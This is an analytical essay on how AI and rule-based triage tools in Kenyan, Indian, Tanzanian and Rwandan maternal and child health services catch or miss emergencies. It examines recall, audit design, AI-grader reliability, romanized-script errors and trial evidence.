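Judging urgency is hard even when the message is short and clear. In Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* (2025), Rajasekharan, Jacaranda's co-director, explains that when a pregnant woman in Kenya writes that her baby is not playing, she means that it is moving less in the womb, a danger sign. An AI without local training often misclassifies this as a question about a newborn's development. If PROMPTS made that mistake, the woman would get a reply about developmental milestones, and her message would not reach the nurses' urgent queue.

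Jacaranda first had people verify the AI's guidance. Rajasekharan says Jacaranda allowed more automatic replies once it was confident that the model did at least as well as a person, and that it now relies on audits and periodic reviews.

### Eighteen nurses for 15,000 questions

A team of 18 nurses works around the clock, answering messages and auditing replies. At 15,000 questions a day, with 7% flagged as urgent, they receive about 1,050 urgent messages daily. Rajasekharan's figures for April 2025 were 10,000 questions a day and 5% urgent, or about 500 urgent messages.

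If each nurse works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 work on any given day, and about four are on duty at any hour. Each nurse then receives about 80 flagged messages per shift, or one every six minutes. If a flagged message takes five minutes on average, including phone calls, the urgent queue would take 88 of the 103 nurse-hours available each day, leaving 15 for breaks, audits and the questions that the model could not answer. If the average were six minutes, the urgent queue would take all the available hours.

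These handling times are assumptions, and many flagged messages may need only a short text. But messages also bunch together at certain hours, and a nurse on the phone with one woman cannot call the next. Without the software, the nurses would have to read and answer all 15,000 messages, with about 25 seconds for each. Sending them only the flagged messages makes the service possible, but the software then determines which messages they see.

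### Who catches an urgent message marked routine

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, who studies AI policy at Virginia Tech, told NPR he worried about whether anyone would catch the mistake, and how quickly, if a woman described something urgent and the system treated it as routine. The closest answer in the same report is from Javan Waita, Jacaranda's director of programmes in Kenya, who says that people are responsible for the quality of outgoing messages and that "we audit the quality of the answers". An audit can find such a mistake, but probably only after the woman has acted on the reply. Jacaranda does not appear to have published how many replies the nurses audit, how they choose them or what they find.

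The woman may also catch the mistake. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, describes an earlier version of PROMPTS that asked women whether the information had answered their question. If a woman replied "Yes", the system closed her case. If she replied "No", wrote something else or did not respond, it alerted the help desk. This safeguard works well when the woman can tell that the answer missed the point. But a woman with blurred vision who has just read that headaches are common in pregnancy may well reply "Yes", which would close her case.

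Suppose, then, that the nurses audited a random 1% of the unflagged messages, and that one unflagged message in 1,000 was a missed emergency.

| | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged messages | 13,950 | 418,500 |
| Missed emergencies among them | 14 | about 420 |
| Messages audited | 140 | about 4,200 |
| Missed emergencies expected in the audit | 0.14 | 4 |
| Chance that the audit contains at least one | 13% | 98% |

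A day's audit would usually find no missed emergencies. A month's audit would almost certainly find some, but would give only a rough estimate of the total. Four in 4,200 messages would be consistent with anywhere from about 110 to 1,000 missed emergencies a month. Nurses could also record how many flagged messages were real emergencies, to estimate recall, the share of emergencies that are flagged. If half of the month's 31,500 flagged messages were real emergencies, recall would be between about 94% and 99%. At two minutes per message, the audit would take less than five nurse-hours a day.

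But the audit would not catch 99% of the emergencies the software missed. Even if it found none in a month, the software could still have missed up to about 300. A mistake that affects only one rare phrase, or a language few users write in, could go unnoticed for months. The nurse who later reads the message also has only the text, and may have to phone the woman to learn whether a headache was harmless.

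Jacaranda's routine monitoring does not fill this gap. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) describes its PROMPTS Health Score, which combines how long women take to enrol, the share who consent, the share of messages delivered, the share of incoming messages resolved, and how quickly data pass between parts of the system.

These measures help find technical faults. In Ghana, response times rose from under 2 seconds to 45 seconds within a month, although the usual outage monitors showed nothing offline. About 5% of the 27,000 mothers there had no recorded pregnancy status, and the system kept trying to process their records, which slowed it down for everyone. But none of the five measures checks whether a message's urgency was judged correctly. If a woman's emergency was missed and she received a quick but wrong reply, her message would probably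 still count as resolved.

Williams also reports that in 2024 Jacaranda noticed a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were resending the same question while they waited for the human help desk. Jacaranda retrained the model to answer more topics itself. Response times fell, but human oversight also decreased because fewer questions reached a person.

### How well the software recognises emergencies

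Jacaranda does not appear to have published the recall of its current system. It has published figures for two earlier systems, but they measure how well the software recognised the topic of a message, not how well it recognised an emergency.

Jacaranda built one of these, TRIM-AI, with Pennsylvania State University and has used it in the service since June 2022, Zhang and colleagues report. The program estimated how likely a message was to belong to each of 58 topics, such as bleeding or back pain. Experts had given each topic a risk score, and the program averaged these scores, weighted by the probabilities:

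risk of the message = sum of (probability of topic × risk score of topic)

A message might have a 90% chance of being about diet and a 10% chance of being about bleeding, according to the program's estimates. With invented risk scores of 5 for diet and 100 for bleeding, the message's average risk is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. Ranking by this average can put a message with a one-in-ten chance of being about bleeding far down the queue.

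Zhang and colleagues tested TRIM-AI on messages that help desk staff had labelled by topic, and report a weighted F1 score of 0.774. F1 combines precision, the share of messages given a label that belong under it, with recall, the share of messages belonging under a label that were given it. The weighting gives common topics the most influence, so a rare emergency barely affects the score. For bleeding they report only precision. Of the messages that TRIM-AI labelled as bleeding, 78.3% were about bleeding, up from 59.6% with the program it replaced. Without recall, readers can't tell how many women wrote about bleeding and got a different label.

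They also compared the two programs on 5,323 live messages over two weeks, by how often women replied that the automatic answer had helped. This measures satisfaction, and at Penda users' ratings were a poor indicator of whether advice was harmful.

Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) reports 87% precision and 84% recall for a later classifier, again for identifying topics. An average over all topics combines harmless mix-ups with errors that hide an emergency, which matter far more. Jacaranda Health's *PROMPTS* says that today's language model helps distinguish routine questions from more serious ones, but gives no accuracy figure.

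*Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya* (Ngao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured what share of urgent messages software could find in texts from Mobile WACh, a separate Kenyan service. Nurses labelled 11,129 messages and judged that 21.4% needed a reply immediately or within two hours. The researchers considered a model useful for triage if it found 95% of the urgent messages and ruled out at least 30% of all messages. None of their models met this standard, and the one with the best F1 score found only 45% of the urgent messages.

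Those models are several generations old, but one of the difficulties remains, because many texts make sense only as part of a conversation. In one case, the software had to classify the message "yeah", which was a woman's reply to a nurse who had asked whether she still had a headache. The share of urgent messages was also three times the share that PROMPTS flags. This doesn't prove that PROMPTS misses most emergencies, since the two services may differ in their users and in what they count as urgent, but it does show how much a flag rate depends on the definition of urgency.

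*MATRI* (2026) reports on a maternal health assistant tested in English, Hindi and Assamese, and shows that a developer can publish the missing numbers. The assistant escalated 131 of 135 immediate emergencies (97%) but only 108 of 135 cases that needed care the same day (80%). It missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. An overall figure would have hidden these differences, although the counts by language are too small to show that performance really differs between them.

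In the same test, the assistant's high recall came with false alarms. It escalated 24 of the 180 routine messages, or 13%. If PROMPTS raised false alarms at that rate, its nurses would receive nearly 1,900 a day on top of the real emergencies. Their whole urgent queue is now 1,050 messages. Jacaranda therefore can't simply make the software more cautious, because the number of nurses limits how many messages it can usefully flag.

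### What the trial of PROMPTS tested

PROMPTS has also been tested in a large cluster-randomized trial, with health facilities as the clusters. In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) enrolled 6,139 pregnant women at 40 facilities and invited those at the treatment facilities to join the service. About 85% of the invited women reported receiving its messages, compared with under 10% of the others. Interviewers phoned the women late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after birth.

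The researchers grouped the women's answers into six domains and measured the effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that lets effects on different scales be compared. Five domains improved:

- newborn care by 0.09 SD
- knowledge by 0.08 SD
- preparation for birth by 0.08 SD
- routine care seeking by 0.07 SD
- the content of care after birth by 0.06 SD

These gains are small. An improvement of 0.08 SD moves a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Women at the treatment facilities could name 2.0 signs of labour on average, compared with 1.8 at the others.

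Vatsa and colleagues found no significant effect in the sixth domain, seeking care for danger signs, where good triage should matter most. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.08 SD, so the gain could still be as large as in the other domains. This result is hard to reconcile with Jacaranda's 2023 paper, in which the organisation cited its own tests to report that users were 3.51 times as likely as other women to seek care for danger signs. The trial is the stronger evidence, although it relied on women's self-reports and was too small to detect effects on health.

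For most of the trial by Vatsa and colleagues, the help desk used a program that predated TRIM-AI. It put messages through Google Translate and then classified the English text, sending automated guidance in about 86% of cases and passing the rest to staff. Vatsa and colleagues enrolled women between 8 November and 10 December 2021, when all of them were at least 16 weeks pregnant, so even the latest due date fell before the end of May 2022. TRIM-AI went into continuous use in June, by which time almost all of the women had given birth.

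The trial provides no evidence about the accuracy or safety of today's language model. It also can't show that the older help desk was useful, because the scheduled messages that the women also received could have produced all of the gains. The women got 10 to 40 of these messages a month during pregnancy, and the messages covered many of the subjects that the interviewers asked about, such as the signs of labour and how to put a baby to sleep.

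### The cost per woman

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* puts the cost at 74 cents per woman enrolled. Williams cites a more recent estimate of about $2.50 per mother for her whole time with the service. The two figures may include different expenses, so the cost has not necessarily tripled. Software was a small part of the cost in the TRIM-AI period, when the system cost Jacaranda $632 a month to run. NPR reports that the large role of human staff makes the service more accurate but more expensive.

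The cost per woman is low because so many women share 18 nurses. Keeping one nurse on duty day and night takes more than four full-time nurses, whether the service has 700 users or 700,000. A camp clinic could hardly afford that by itself, but it might be able to join a national service. Women would still need a clinic or hospital within reach, because a nurse who recognises an emergency over the phone can do little for them otherwise. Smisha Agarwal, who directs global digital health at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions.

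## Emergency triage by WhatsApp in India

Noora Health, a nonprofit, works with Indian hospitals to teach families how to care for mothers and newborns, and afterwards answers their questions on WhatsApp. Its nurses get more than 50,000 medical queries a month. They write the replies themselves, whereas PROMPTS lets a language model answer common questions. Noora's software only marks messages that look like emergencies. If it misses an emergency, a nurse should still read the message eventually, but perhaps hours too late.

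### Separating interpretation from decision

In the first version of Noora's triage system, a language model read each message together with a list of danger signs, decided whether it was an emergency and gave its reasons. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) explains why Noora gave this up. To find out why the model had made a mistake, staff had to read its reasoning one message at a time. When they changed its instructions to fix one kind of mistake, they had to rerun the whole evaluation in case the change had caused another. The list also left out much of what clinicians knew. For example, fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child, and clinicians handled such differences with a decision tree that nobody had written down.

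The replacement, TRACE, uses a language model to identify the symptoms a message describes, and 231 fixed rules written by Noora's clinicians to determine whether those symptoms amount to an emergency. The rules resemble the decision trees that health workers follow on tablets when they see sick children, except that the answers come from a patient's own words.

Suppose a woman writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", which is Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby is not moving". TRACE handles the message as follows:

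1. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates it into English.
2. The model looks for symptoms, using a vocabulary in which clinicians matched 745 phrases that patients use to 184 standard symptoms. Here it returns "reduced fetal movement".
3. The model notes any stage of pregnancy or infant's age that the message mentions. TRACE also looks up the woman's record, which shows her type of care and may include her due date and trimester.
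4. The rules decide. For a woman in routine pregnancy care, reduced fetal movement is not an emergency in the first trimester, but it is one in the second and third.
5. A nurse sees the result and can overrule it.

Women do not normally feel the baby move in the first trimester, so a message reporting no movement may be only a worry. In the third trimester, the same message can mean that the baby is in danger. The model extracts the same symptom in both cases, and the rule separates them by trimester. If an outdated record still puts the woman in the first trimester and her message does not mention how far along she is, the rule gives the wrong answer.

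Of the 231 rules, 141 need only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination in pregnancy, for example, becomes an emergency when the woman also has a fever.

### Why the written rules mattered most

Jagga and colleagues tested the systems on 427 real queries kept out of development. Noora's clinicians had labelled 147 of these as emergencies. The old system identified 56.5% of the emergencies and TRACE identified 81.0%. These published rates imply that missed emergencies fell from about 64 to about 28.

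| System | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms among 280 routine queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a list of danger signs (old system) | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| One model with the clinicians' rules | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 |

The middle row comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time to see what each part contributes. The researchers kept the old design, in which one model decides alone, but replaced its list of danger signs with the clinicians' rules. Missed emergencies fell from 64 to 24. Moving the decision out of the model, as TRACE does, brought no further gain. TRACE missed four more emergencies than the single model with rules and raised 14 fewer false alarms, but both differences could be chance. An organisation that already has good rules might therefore get most of the benefit by adding them to a model's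 instructions.

TRACE also flagged more messages than the old system, 192 compared with 127. The net increase of 65 included 36 more real emergencies and 29 more false alarms. For a triage service, catching those emergencies is worth the extra false alarms, but overall accuracy barely reflects the improvement, rising from 75% to 76%.

The labels are uncertain. Two clinicians independently labelled all 769 queries in the full data set and agreed on 83% of them. Where they disagreed, the senior clinician's label counted as correct, so the second clinician was right 83% of the time. Even a perfect triage system could not be expected to match every label.

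The labels also follow Noora's protocol, which the rules spell out and the old system never received. So the test shows that TRACE applies this protocol much better than the old system did. Noora plans a randomized trial of its whole chatbot, which may show whether patients benefit.

### Tracing a mistake to its source

The main advantage of the split is that staff can see whether a mistake came from the extraction or the rules. One woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the relevant rule covered only women in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and she was in the general health programme. Clinicians could fix this by widening the rule. Another woman asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother. The rules were fine, so the engineers had to improve the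 extraction.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, a 2026 study of clinical guidelines, describes a similar design, in which a language model extracts facts from the patient's record and a separate program applies the guideline to them. The program always reaches the same decision from the same facts, and a reviewer can inspect each step. But the decision can still be wrong if those facts are wrong or incomplete.

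Noora's clinicians have added 48 rules since TRACE went into use in June 2026. Jagga and colleagues write that clinicians can add rules without causing regressions (new errors in cases that the system used to get right), so the system doesn't need another costly evaluation. A new rule leaves the model's extraction unchanged, but the rule itself can be wrong. After a false alarm about bleeding a month after a caesarean, for example, the proposed repair was to narrow the rule on prolonged bleeding. If clinicians narrow it too far, TRACE could miss a haemorrhage. Noora could check for this cheaply by saving the symptoms extracted from its 769 labelled queries and running each new set of rules on them, which needs no language model.

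The split also costs more. Without translation, TRACE costs 0.093 cents per query, compared with 0.060 cents for the single model with the same rules. The difference is about $17 a month at 50,000 queries, though Jagga and colleagues call it a genuine obstacle to growth.

### What corrections by hurried nurses can show

In use, TRACE has triaged 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. Jagga and colleagues report no increase in missed emergencies, based on the number that nurses reported, but they do not give that number.

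Nurses have little time to correct labels. Stanford Impact Labs' *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging* describes a team of 20 that handles around 10,000 messages a day across India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. Even if all 20 worked an eight-hour shift every day, each would have about a minute per message. Jagga and colleagues did not use the nurses' labels as the reference standard for their test, because nurses under time pressure can make mistakes or depart from the protocol. But the claim about missed emergencies in daily use is based on those labels.

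The test results also suggest that the nurses' reports are an imprecise measure. If TRACE had cut missed emergencies in daily use by as much as it did in the test, nurses should have seen them fall by more than half, a much stronger result than the reported "no increase". The improvement may have been smaller in practice, or nurses may record only some of the emergencies that the software misses, because correcting the label is an extra task on top of sending the family to hospital.

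False alarms show a similar gap. By the clinicians' labels, 38% of TRACE's flags in the test were wrong, about twice the share that nurses marked as wrong in daily use. Nurses may leave some false alarms uncorrected. The test queries were probably also harder than ordinary ones, since TRACE flagged 26% of the routine queries in the test but only 18.7% of all queries, including emergencies, in daily use. So neither the test's share of false alarms nor its recall can be assumed to hold in daily use.

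If recall in use is also 81%, though, and the nurses have judged the flags correctly, TRACE would have flagged about 23,500 real emergencies and missed about 5,500, or one in every 23 unflagged messages. A clinician who read 200 unflagged messages at random would expect to find about nine missed emergencies. At three minutes per message, this review would take ten hours and reveal far more about missed emergencies than the nurses' corrections do. Noora plans to check the clinical accuracy of those corrections, which would help, but the check also needs to include messages that nobody corrected.

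A flag helps only if someone is there to see it. An older project page from Noora Health lists live support from 7am to 9pm, six days a week. On that schedule, a message sent just after 9pm on the night before the day off would wait 34 hours, whether or not the software flagged it.

### MATRI's layers of evaluation

The developers of MATRI, the Indian maternal health assistant, designed its evaluation for a project with few experts. MATRI answers women directly, so a nurse does not read each message as at Noora. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, describe three chances to catch an emergency:

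- Written patterns look for phrases such as "heavy bleeding", or a severe headache together with a mention of vision.
- If no pattern matches, software compares the meaning of the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies.
- If that finds nothing, a language model drafts an answer from medical guidelines and must put an urgency label on its first line. The software reads the label and can replace the answer with advice that experts wrote in advance.

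The researchers tested triage and the search for guideline passages separately before testing the whole chatbot. Partners with medical expertise wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled each by urgency, and the researchers turned the profiles into questions like those women send. This let them test triage without asking an expert to judge every new output. They also created 100 artificial questions to test whether the software found the right guideline passages. An AI grader then compared four versions of the chatbot on 781 real questions, and three maternal health experts reviewed a small share of the answers.

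In the triage test, MATRI missed 31 of the 270 cases that needed urgent care, including 4 immediate emergencies and 27 same-day cases. It labeled another 14 immediate emergencies as same-day. The 97% recall for immediate emergencies counts those 14 as successes, although a woman with severe bleeding, for example, needs care immediately. MATRI gave the correct urgency in 117 of 135 immediate emergencies, or 87%.

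The expert review was less informative about missed emergencies in real questions. The experts checked all 17 cases in which MATRI sent a prepared message, and agreed with all four of its emergency referrals. But MATRI had refused one woman's message as off-topic when she vaguely described pain that might have been a crisis. The experts did not check the other 764 questions for missed emergencies in the same way. They rated 59 ordinary answers and found no serious safety problems, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

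The AI grader did find one fault that took no medical knowledge to recognise. MATRI scored lower on replying in the user's language when the safety system was on, because the prepared emergency messages were in English. A Hindi speaker with an emergency could have received the most important message in a language she did not read. The researchers concluded that they needed to translate these messages before deployment.

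### How the researchers repaired the AI grader

At first the AI grader agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. The experts' comments revealed two systematic mistakes. The grader marked down answers that admitted uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked advice as wrong when the advice followed Indian guidelines that differed from what the grader had learned elsewhere.

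The researchers gave it the guideline passages the chatbot had used and told it to check whether those passages supported each claim, instead of relying on its own knowledge. Jha and colleagues report that this substantially improved agreement without retraining, but they do not give a new figure on the same measure as the 68.3%.

They later compared the grader with the three experts on the 59 ordinary answers, using 120 expert ratings. On a three-point scale for correctness, the grader came within half a point of the experts' average for 81% of the answers. Individual experts came that close to their colleagues 78% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grader had become as good as an expert, because most answers were good, and a grader that gave nearly everything the top mark would also have come close much of the time.

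A measure that corrects for chance agreement, on which 1 is perfect agreement, gives a less favourable result. The grader scored 0.31 against the experts, and the experts scored 0.45 among themselves. For communication quality, the grader scored 0.045 and the experts 0.14, so even the experts hardly agreed on what good communication was.

The repair is also limited by what the chatbot retrieves. If the chatbot misses the passage on a danger sign, the grader does not receive it either, and an incomplete answer can look well supported. Jha and colleagues therefore use the grader mainly to compare versions of the chatbot and leave the final judgment on safety to clinicians. This division is sensible because a few dozen expert ratings can reveal a grader's tendencies but cannot show that it will recognise a rare emergency.

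### Messages typed in Roman letters

Both systems have to read messages as women type them. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that 83% of those in Hindi and 73% of those in Telugu were in Roman letters instead of the language's own script. Romanized text has no standard spelling, and people mix in English words. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) notes that three widely used multilingual benchmarks for language models contain no romanized text.

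Khullar and colleagues had several models sort 3,153 real messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. Every model did worse on romanized text, by as much as 24 points of weighted F1 for some combinations of language and model. The researchers also produced 453 existing health prompts in both scripts, to check whether the women who typed in Roman letters had simply asked harder questions. Scores on the romanized versions were still 5.4 points lower on average.

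The errors were mostly not missed emergencies, however. The figures below are averages for the four best models.

| | Own script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergencies labelled as non-emergencies | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergencies labelled as having too little information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Routine messages labelled as having too little information | 12.8% | 25.2% |
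| Routine messages labelled as emergencies | 3.8% | 7.4% |

When messages were written in Roman letters, the models labelled more of them unclear and recognised almost as many emergencies. For every 1,000 routine messages, they would label about 124 more as unclear and raise 36 more false alarms. Following up the unclear messages would mainly take up nurses' time, but if the service treated them as routine, it would miss nearly a fifth of its emergencies through this label alone.

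Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at the organisation they studied. They applied the average loss in performance to everyone the organisation has reached who might use Roman letters, and many of the errors would be routine messages marked as unclear. We can therefore infer little from the estimate about how many women would come to harm.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite every message in the language's own script and then reason step by step, its recall for romanized emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Either the rewriting or the reasoning may have caused the drop. Recall rose to 69.3% when they accepted the model's confident first answers and applied the extra steps only to messages it had labelled as having too little information, which made up 24% of the total.

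The study also suggests that a design like TRACE can help when a model interprets a message correctly but makes the wrong decision. In one smaller model, such cases made up 73% of the errors on real romanized Hindi messages. Fixed rules can prevent many of them because the model no longer makes the decision. But for Telugu and Kannada, 74% and 81% of the errors came from misinterpreting the message, and no rule can correct a symptom that the model never extracted. In one serious example, a woman wrote that she was seven months pregnant and could not feel the baby move, and the model interpreted this as a question about a seven-month-old baby.

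Newer models may read such messages better than the ones Khullar and colleagues tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. But *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) found that models with downloadable weights still got steadily worse as users mixed more English into romanized Indian languages. A clinic that tests a tool on clean text may therefore underestimate both the nurses' workload and the risk of misunderstanding. The clinic needs to test the tool on a sample of real messages and separate the results by language and script.

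### What a place without clinicians could borrow

A camp without a clinician could start with rules that experts elsewhere have written and maintain. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had a language model follow commercial guidelines that nurses use for telephone triage. The model chose a guideline and answered its questions, and the first "yes" determined how urgently the caller needed care. The urgency level was right in 95% of cases, compared with 47% when a model decided without the guidelines. As at Noora, much of the gain may come from having written rules. The test used brief intake notes, which are easier to read than many texts from patients. A camp would also need permission to use the guidelines.

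Jha and colleagues have published many of MATRI's warning phrases, their scoring criteria and a procedure for reviewing conversations every week. But the phrases alone would not be enough. In the triage test, the phrases and the comparison with known emergencies together produced only 103 escalations, so they caught at most 38% of the 270 urgent cases. The language model's labels accounted for the rest of the urgent cases MATRI caught.

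Borrowed rules can also conflict. TRACE treats reduced fetal movement in the third trimester as an emergency, whereas MATRI's written pattern for a baby that is not moving calls for same-day care. But MATRI's instructions to its language model list absent movement as an immediate emergency. Somebody with medical training has to settle such differences, taking into account the distance to the hospital. A doctor in another city could do this before launch and review the rules from time to time, without reading every message.

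Local people without medical training could help by collecting the words that women use. Community health workers could report phrases such as the Kenyan "not playing", and a distant clinician could add them to the vocabulary. The health workers could also collect different spellings and check that the prepared emergency messages make sense in each language.

More shared tests may become available. Endless Health and The Agency Fund are giving ten health organisations, including Jacaranda and Penda, $20,000 each to build tests from real health services and release their methods and results under open licences. The tests could help a camp reject a weak tool before trying it on patients. They will cover only how the models perform, so the camp would still need to check whether its patients' messages reach someone who can act on them.

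## Tablet decision trees for sick children

Noora's rules determine only whether a message is an emergency. Older tools guide a health worker from the first question about a sick child to a diagnosis and a dose of medicine. These tools contain no language model. Experts write the whole decision tree in advance, and a tablet displays it one question at a time.

Most of the trees come from Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a guideline that WHO and UNICEF drew up in the 1990s and more than 100 countries have adopted. The paper version is a booklet of charts that many health workers find too slow for daily use. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports that health workers carry out only about half of the recommended assessments. More than 60% of children's outpatient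 visits in sub-Saharan Africa end with an antibiotic, often one the child does not need, and this overuse helps resistant bacteria spread.

### From fever and cough to a treatment

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old boy who has had a fever and a cough for two days. The clinic uses ALMANACH, a tablet version of IMCI from the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, which Bernasconi, Crabbé and colleagues (2019) describe in *Results from one-year use of an electronic Clinical Decision Support System*. The consultation runs roughly like this:

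1. The health worker enters the boy's age and weighs him. The software uses the weight to calculate doses.
2. She checks four danger signs: whether he is lethargic or unconscious, has had convulsions, cannot drink, or vomits everything. A single "yes" should lead to urgent referral.
3. Because he has a cough, she counts his breaths. Fast breathing for his age points to pneumonia, which needs an antibiotic. A normal rate points to an infection of the nose or throat, which usually does not.
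4. Because he has a fever, she takes his temperature and does a rapid malaria test.
5. She measures his upper arm to check for malnutrition, and asks about vaccinations, vitamin A and deworming.
6. The tablet shows a diagnosis and a treatment, which she can follow or ignore.

If the boy has no danger signs, breathes normally and tests negative for malaria, he should go home without an antibiotic. But if the health worker guesses his breathing rate instead of counting it, the tree can give the wrong advice even though its rule is correct.

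A newer tool, ePOCT+, covers children from one day to 14 years old and a wider range of illnesses. It also shows the health worker when to measure oxygen in the blood, haemoglobin, or C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation that can help the worker decide whether a child needs an antibiotic. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation, has a tool called eCARE. Like ALMANACH, it adds branches for typhoid fever and urinary infections to IMCI. eCARE does not appear to have a published evaluation.

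Experts do most of their checking before the tool is used with children, and no expert has to read the advice for each child. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* describes the steps for ePOCT+. A group in each country drafts the decision tree, the health ministry approves it, and the developers test it on written cases and then with health workers. Feedback continues after launch.

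### The ePOCT+ trials in Tanzania and Rwanda

The DYNAMIC project tested ePOCT+ in two countries. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a cluster-randomized trial in 40 Tanzanian primary care facilities, with 44,306 consultations over 11 months. Clinical officers and nurses saw most of the children. Kulinkina and colleagues ran a non-randomized study in 32 Rwandan health centres, where nurses see the children. Half the centres used ePOCT+ from the start, and the other half gave usual care for five months before switching.

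Both studies counted a clinical failure when a child was neither cured nor improved by day 7, or had gone to hospital without a planned admission or referral. The table lists figures for ePOCT+ first and usual care second.

| | Tanzania | Rwanda, first five months |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed, completed tablet records | 23.2% and 70.1% | 24.5% and 70.5% |
| Antibiotic prescribed, if every child without a completed record got one | 42% and 73% | 43.3% and 80.0% |
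| Clinical failure by day 7, completed records | 3.7% and 3.8% | 14.0% and 12.8% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect because it leaves out children whom clinicians treated without completing the tablet's questions. The second row includes them under the most pessimistic assumption. The Tanzanian figures in that row follow from the trial's published counts. Kulinkina and colleagues think the true reduction is closer to the second row.

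As a separate check, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024), in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, sent clinical officers to watch 450 consultations in 18 of the trial's facilities in Tanzania. The officers saw clinicians prescribe antibiotics to 37.3% of children where ePOCT+ was in use and 76.4% elsewhere. Even by the cautious estimates, prescribing was much lower with ePOCT+.

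The tree may not account for the whole effect. Facilities with ePOCT+ also received the extra tests, and a mentoring team visited the Tanzanian ones every two or three months and contacted them three or four times a month. Dashboards compared each facility's antibiotic prescribing with that of the others, so a clinic that prescribed unusually often stood out. Neither trial separates the effects of the tree, the tests, the dashboards and the mentoring.

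The dashboards also depended on what clinicians recorded. On days when observers were present, the tablet records in facilities with ePOCT+ showed antibiotics for 30.6% of children, about seven percentage points below what the observers saw. A supervisor can still use such figures to spot an outlier, but a clinic can look better by recording fewer antibiotics.

### What a call on day 7 can detect

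Prescribing fewer antibiotics would not be an improvement if more children stayed ill. Research assistants who did not know which clinics used ePOCT+ therefore phoned families about a week after the visit to ask about the child's health.

In Tanzania, the adjusted risk of clinical failure was 3% lower with ePOCT+ (95% confidence interval 15% lower to 10% higher). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of less than 30%, so the tool met their standard. In Rwanda, the adjusted risk was 7% higher (95% confidence interval 3% lower to 18% higher), which also met the standard.

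The Rwandan results on rarer, more serious events are less reassuring. Among children with completed records, 43 of 6,520 (0.66%) in the ePOCT+ group died or later went to hospital without a referral, compared with 25 of 6,932 (0.36%) under usual care. Nearly all of these were hospital stays, and most of the children who went to hospital had recovered or improved by day 7. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the first group of health centres had sicker children to begin with, because they found no significant difference when they compared the second group before and after it switched to ePOCT+. But the estimated risk in that comparison was 64% higher with ePOCT+, with an interval from 6% lower to 185% higher. Differences between health centres cannot explain that estimate, because the same centres were compared with themselves, but a change of season could.

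In the randomized Tanzanian trial, there were 57 later hospital stays without a referral and 9 deaths among children seen at clinics using ePOCT+, compared with 50 such stays and 11 deaths among those seen at other clinics. These results make a doubling of such hospital stays unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller increase.

One clinic could learn much less from its own calls. The Tanzanian trial needed 17,100 children in each group to exclude a rise in clinical failure from 3% to 3.9%. A typical facility with ePOCT+ enrolled 127 children a month and would take 11 years to reach that number. Its staff could still use the calls to detect a sudden, large deterioration in outcomes and to identify children who needed to come back. The Tanzanian callers encouraged families to bring such children back.

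Follow-up calls miss families without telephones. In Rwanda, community health workers visited some of the families whom callers couldn't reach. The workers reported clinical failure so much less often than the callers that the researchers suspected bad data and excluded the visits. The study then had no usable outcome for about 30% of children. A camp that sends community health workers in place of callers could get falsely reassuring reports too, so it would need to repeat some of the visits to check them.

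After the Rwandan trial, the team amended its protocol for routine use of ePOCT+ and removed the day-7 follow-up, so the decision tree stayed in use without the check that had supported its safety.

### Answers without examinations

ePOCT+ does not let a clinician move on until she has answered the questions about IMCI's symptoms and signs, apart from height and arm circumference. In the observed consultations, clinicians with the tool used it from start to finish 95% of the time. Yet Tan and colleagues' observers saw them check only 46% of 14 major symptoms and signs on average, compared with 26% in facilities without it. Clinicians asked about convulsions in 33% of consultations and counted breaths for 29% of the children who needed it.

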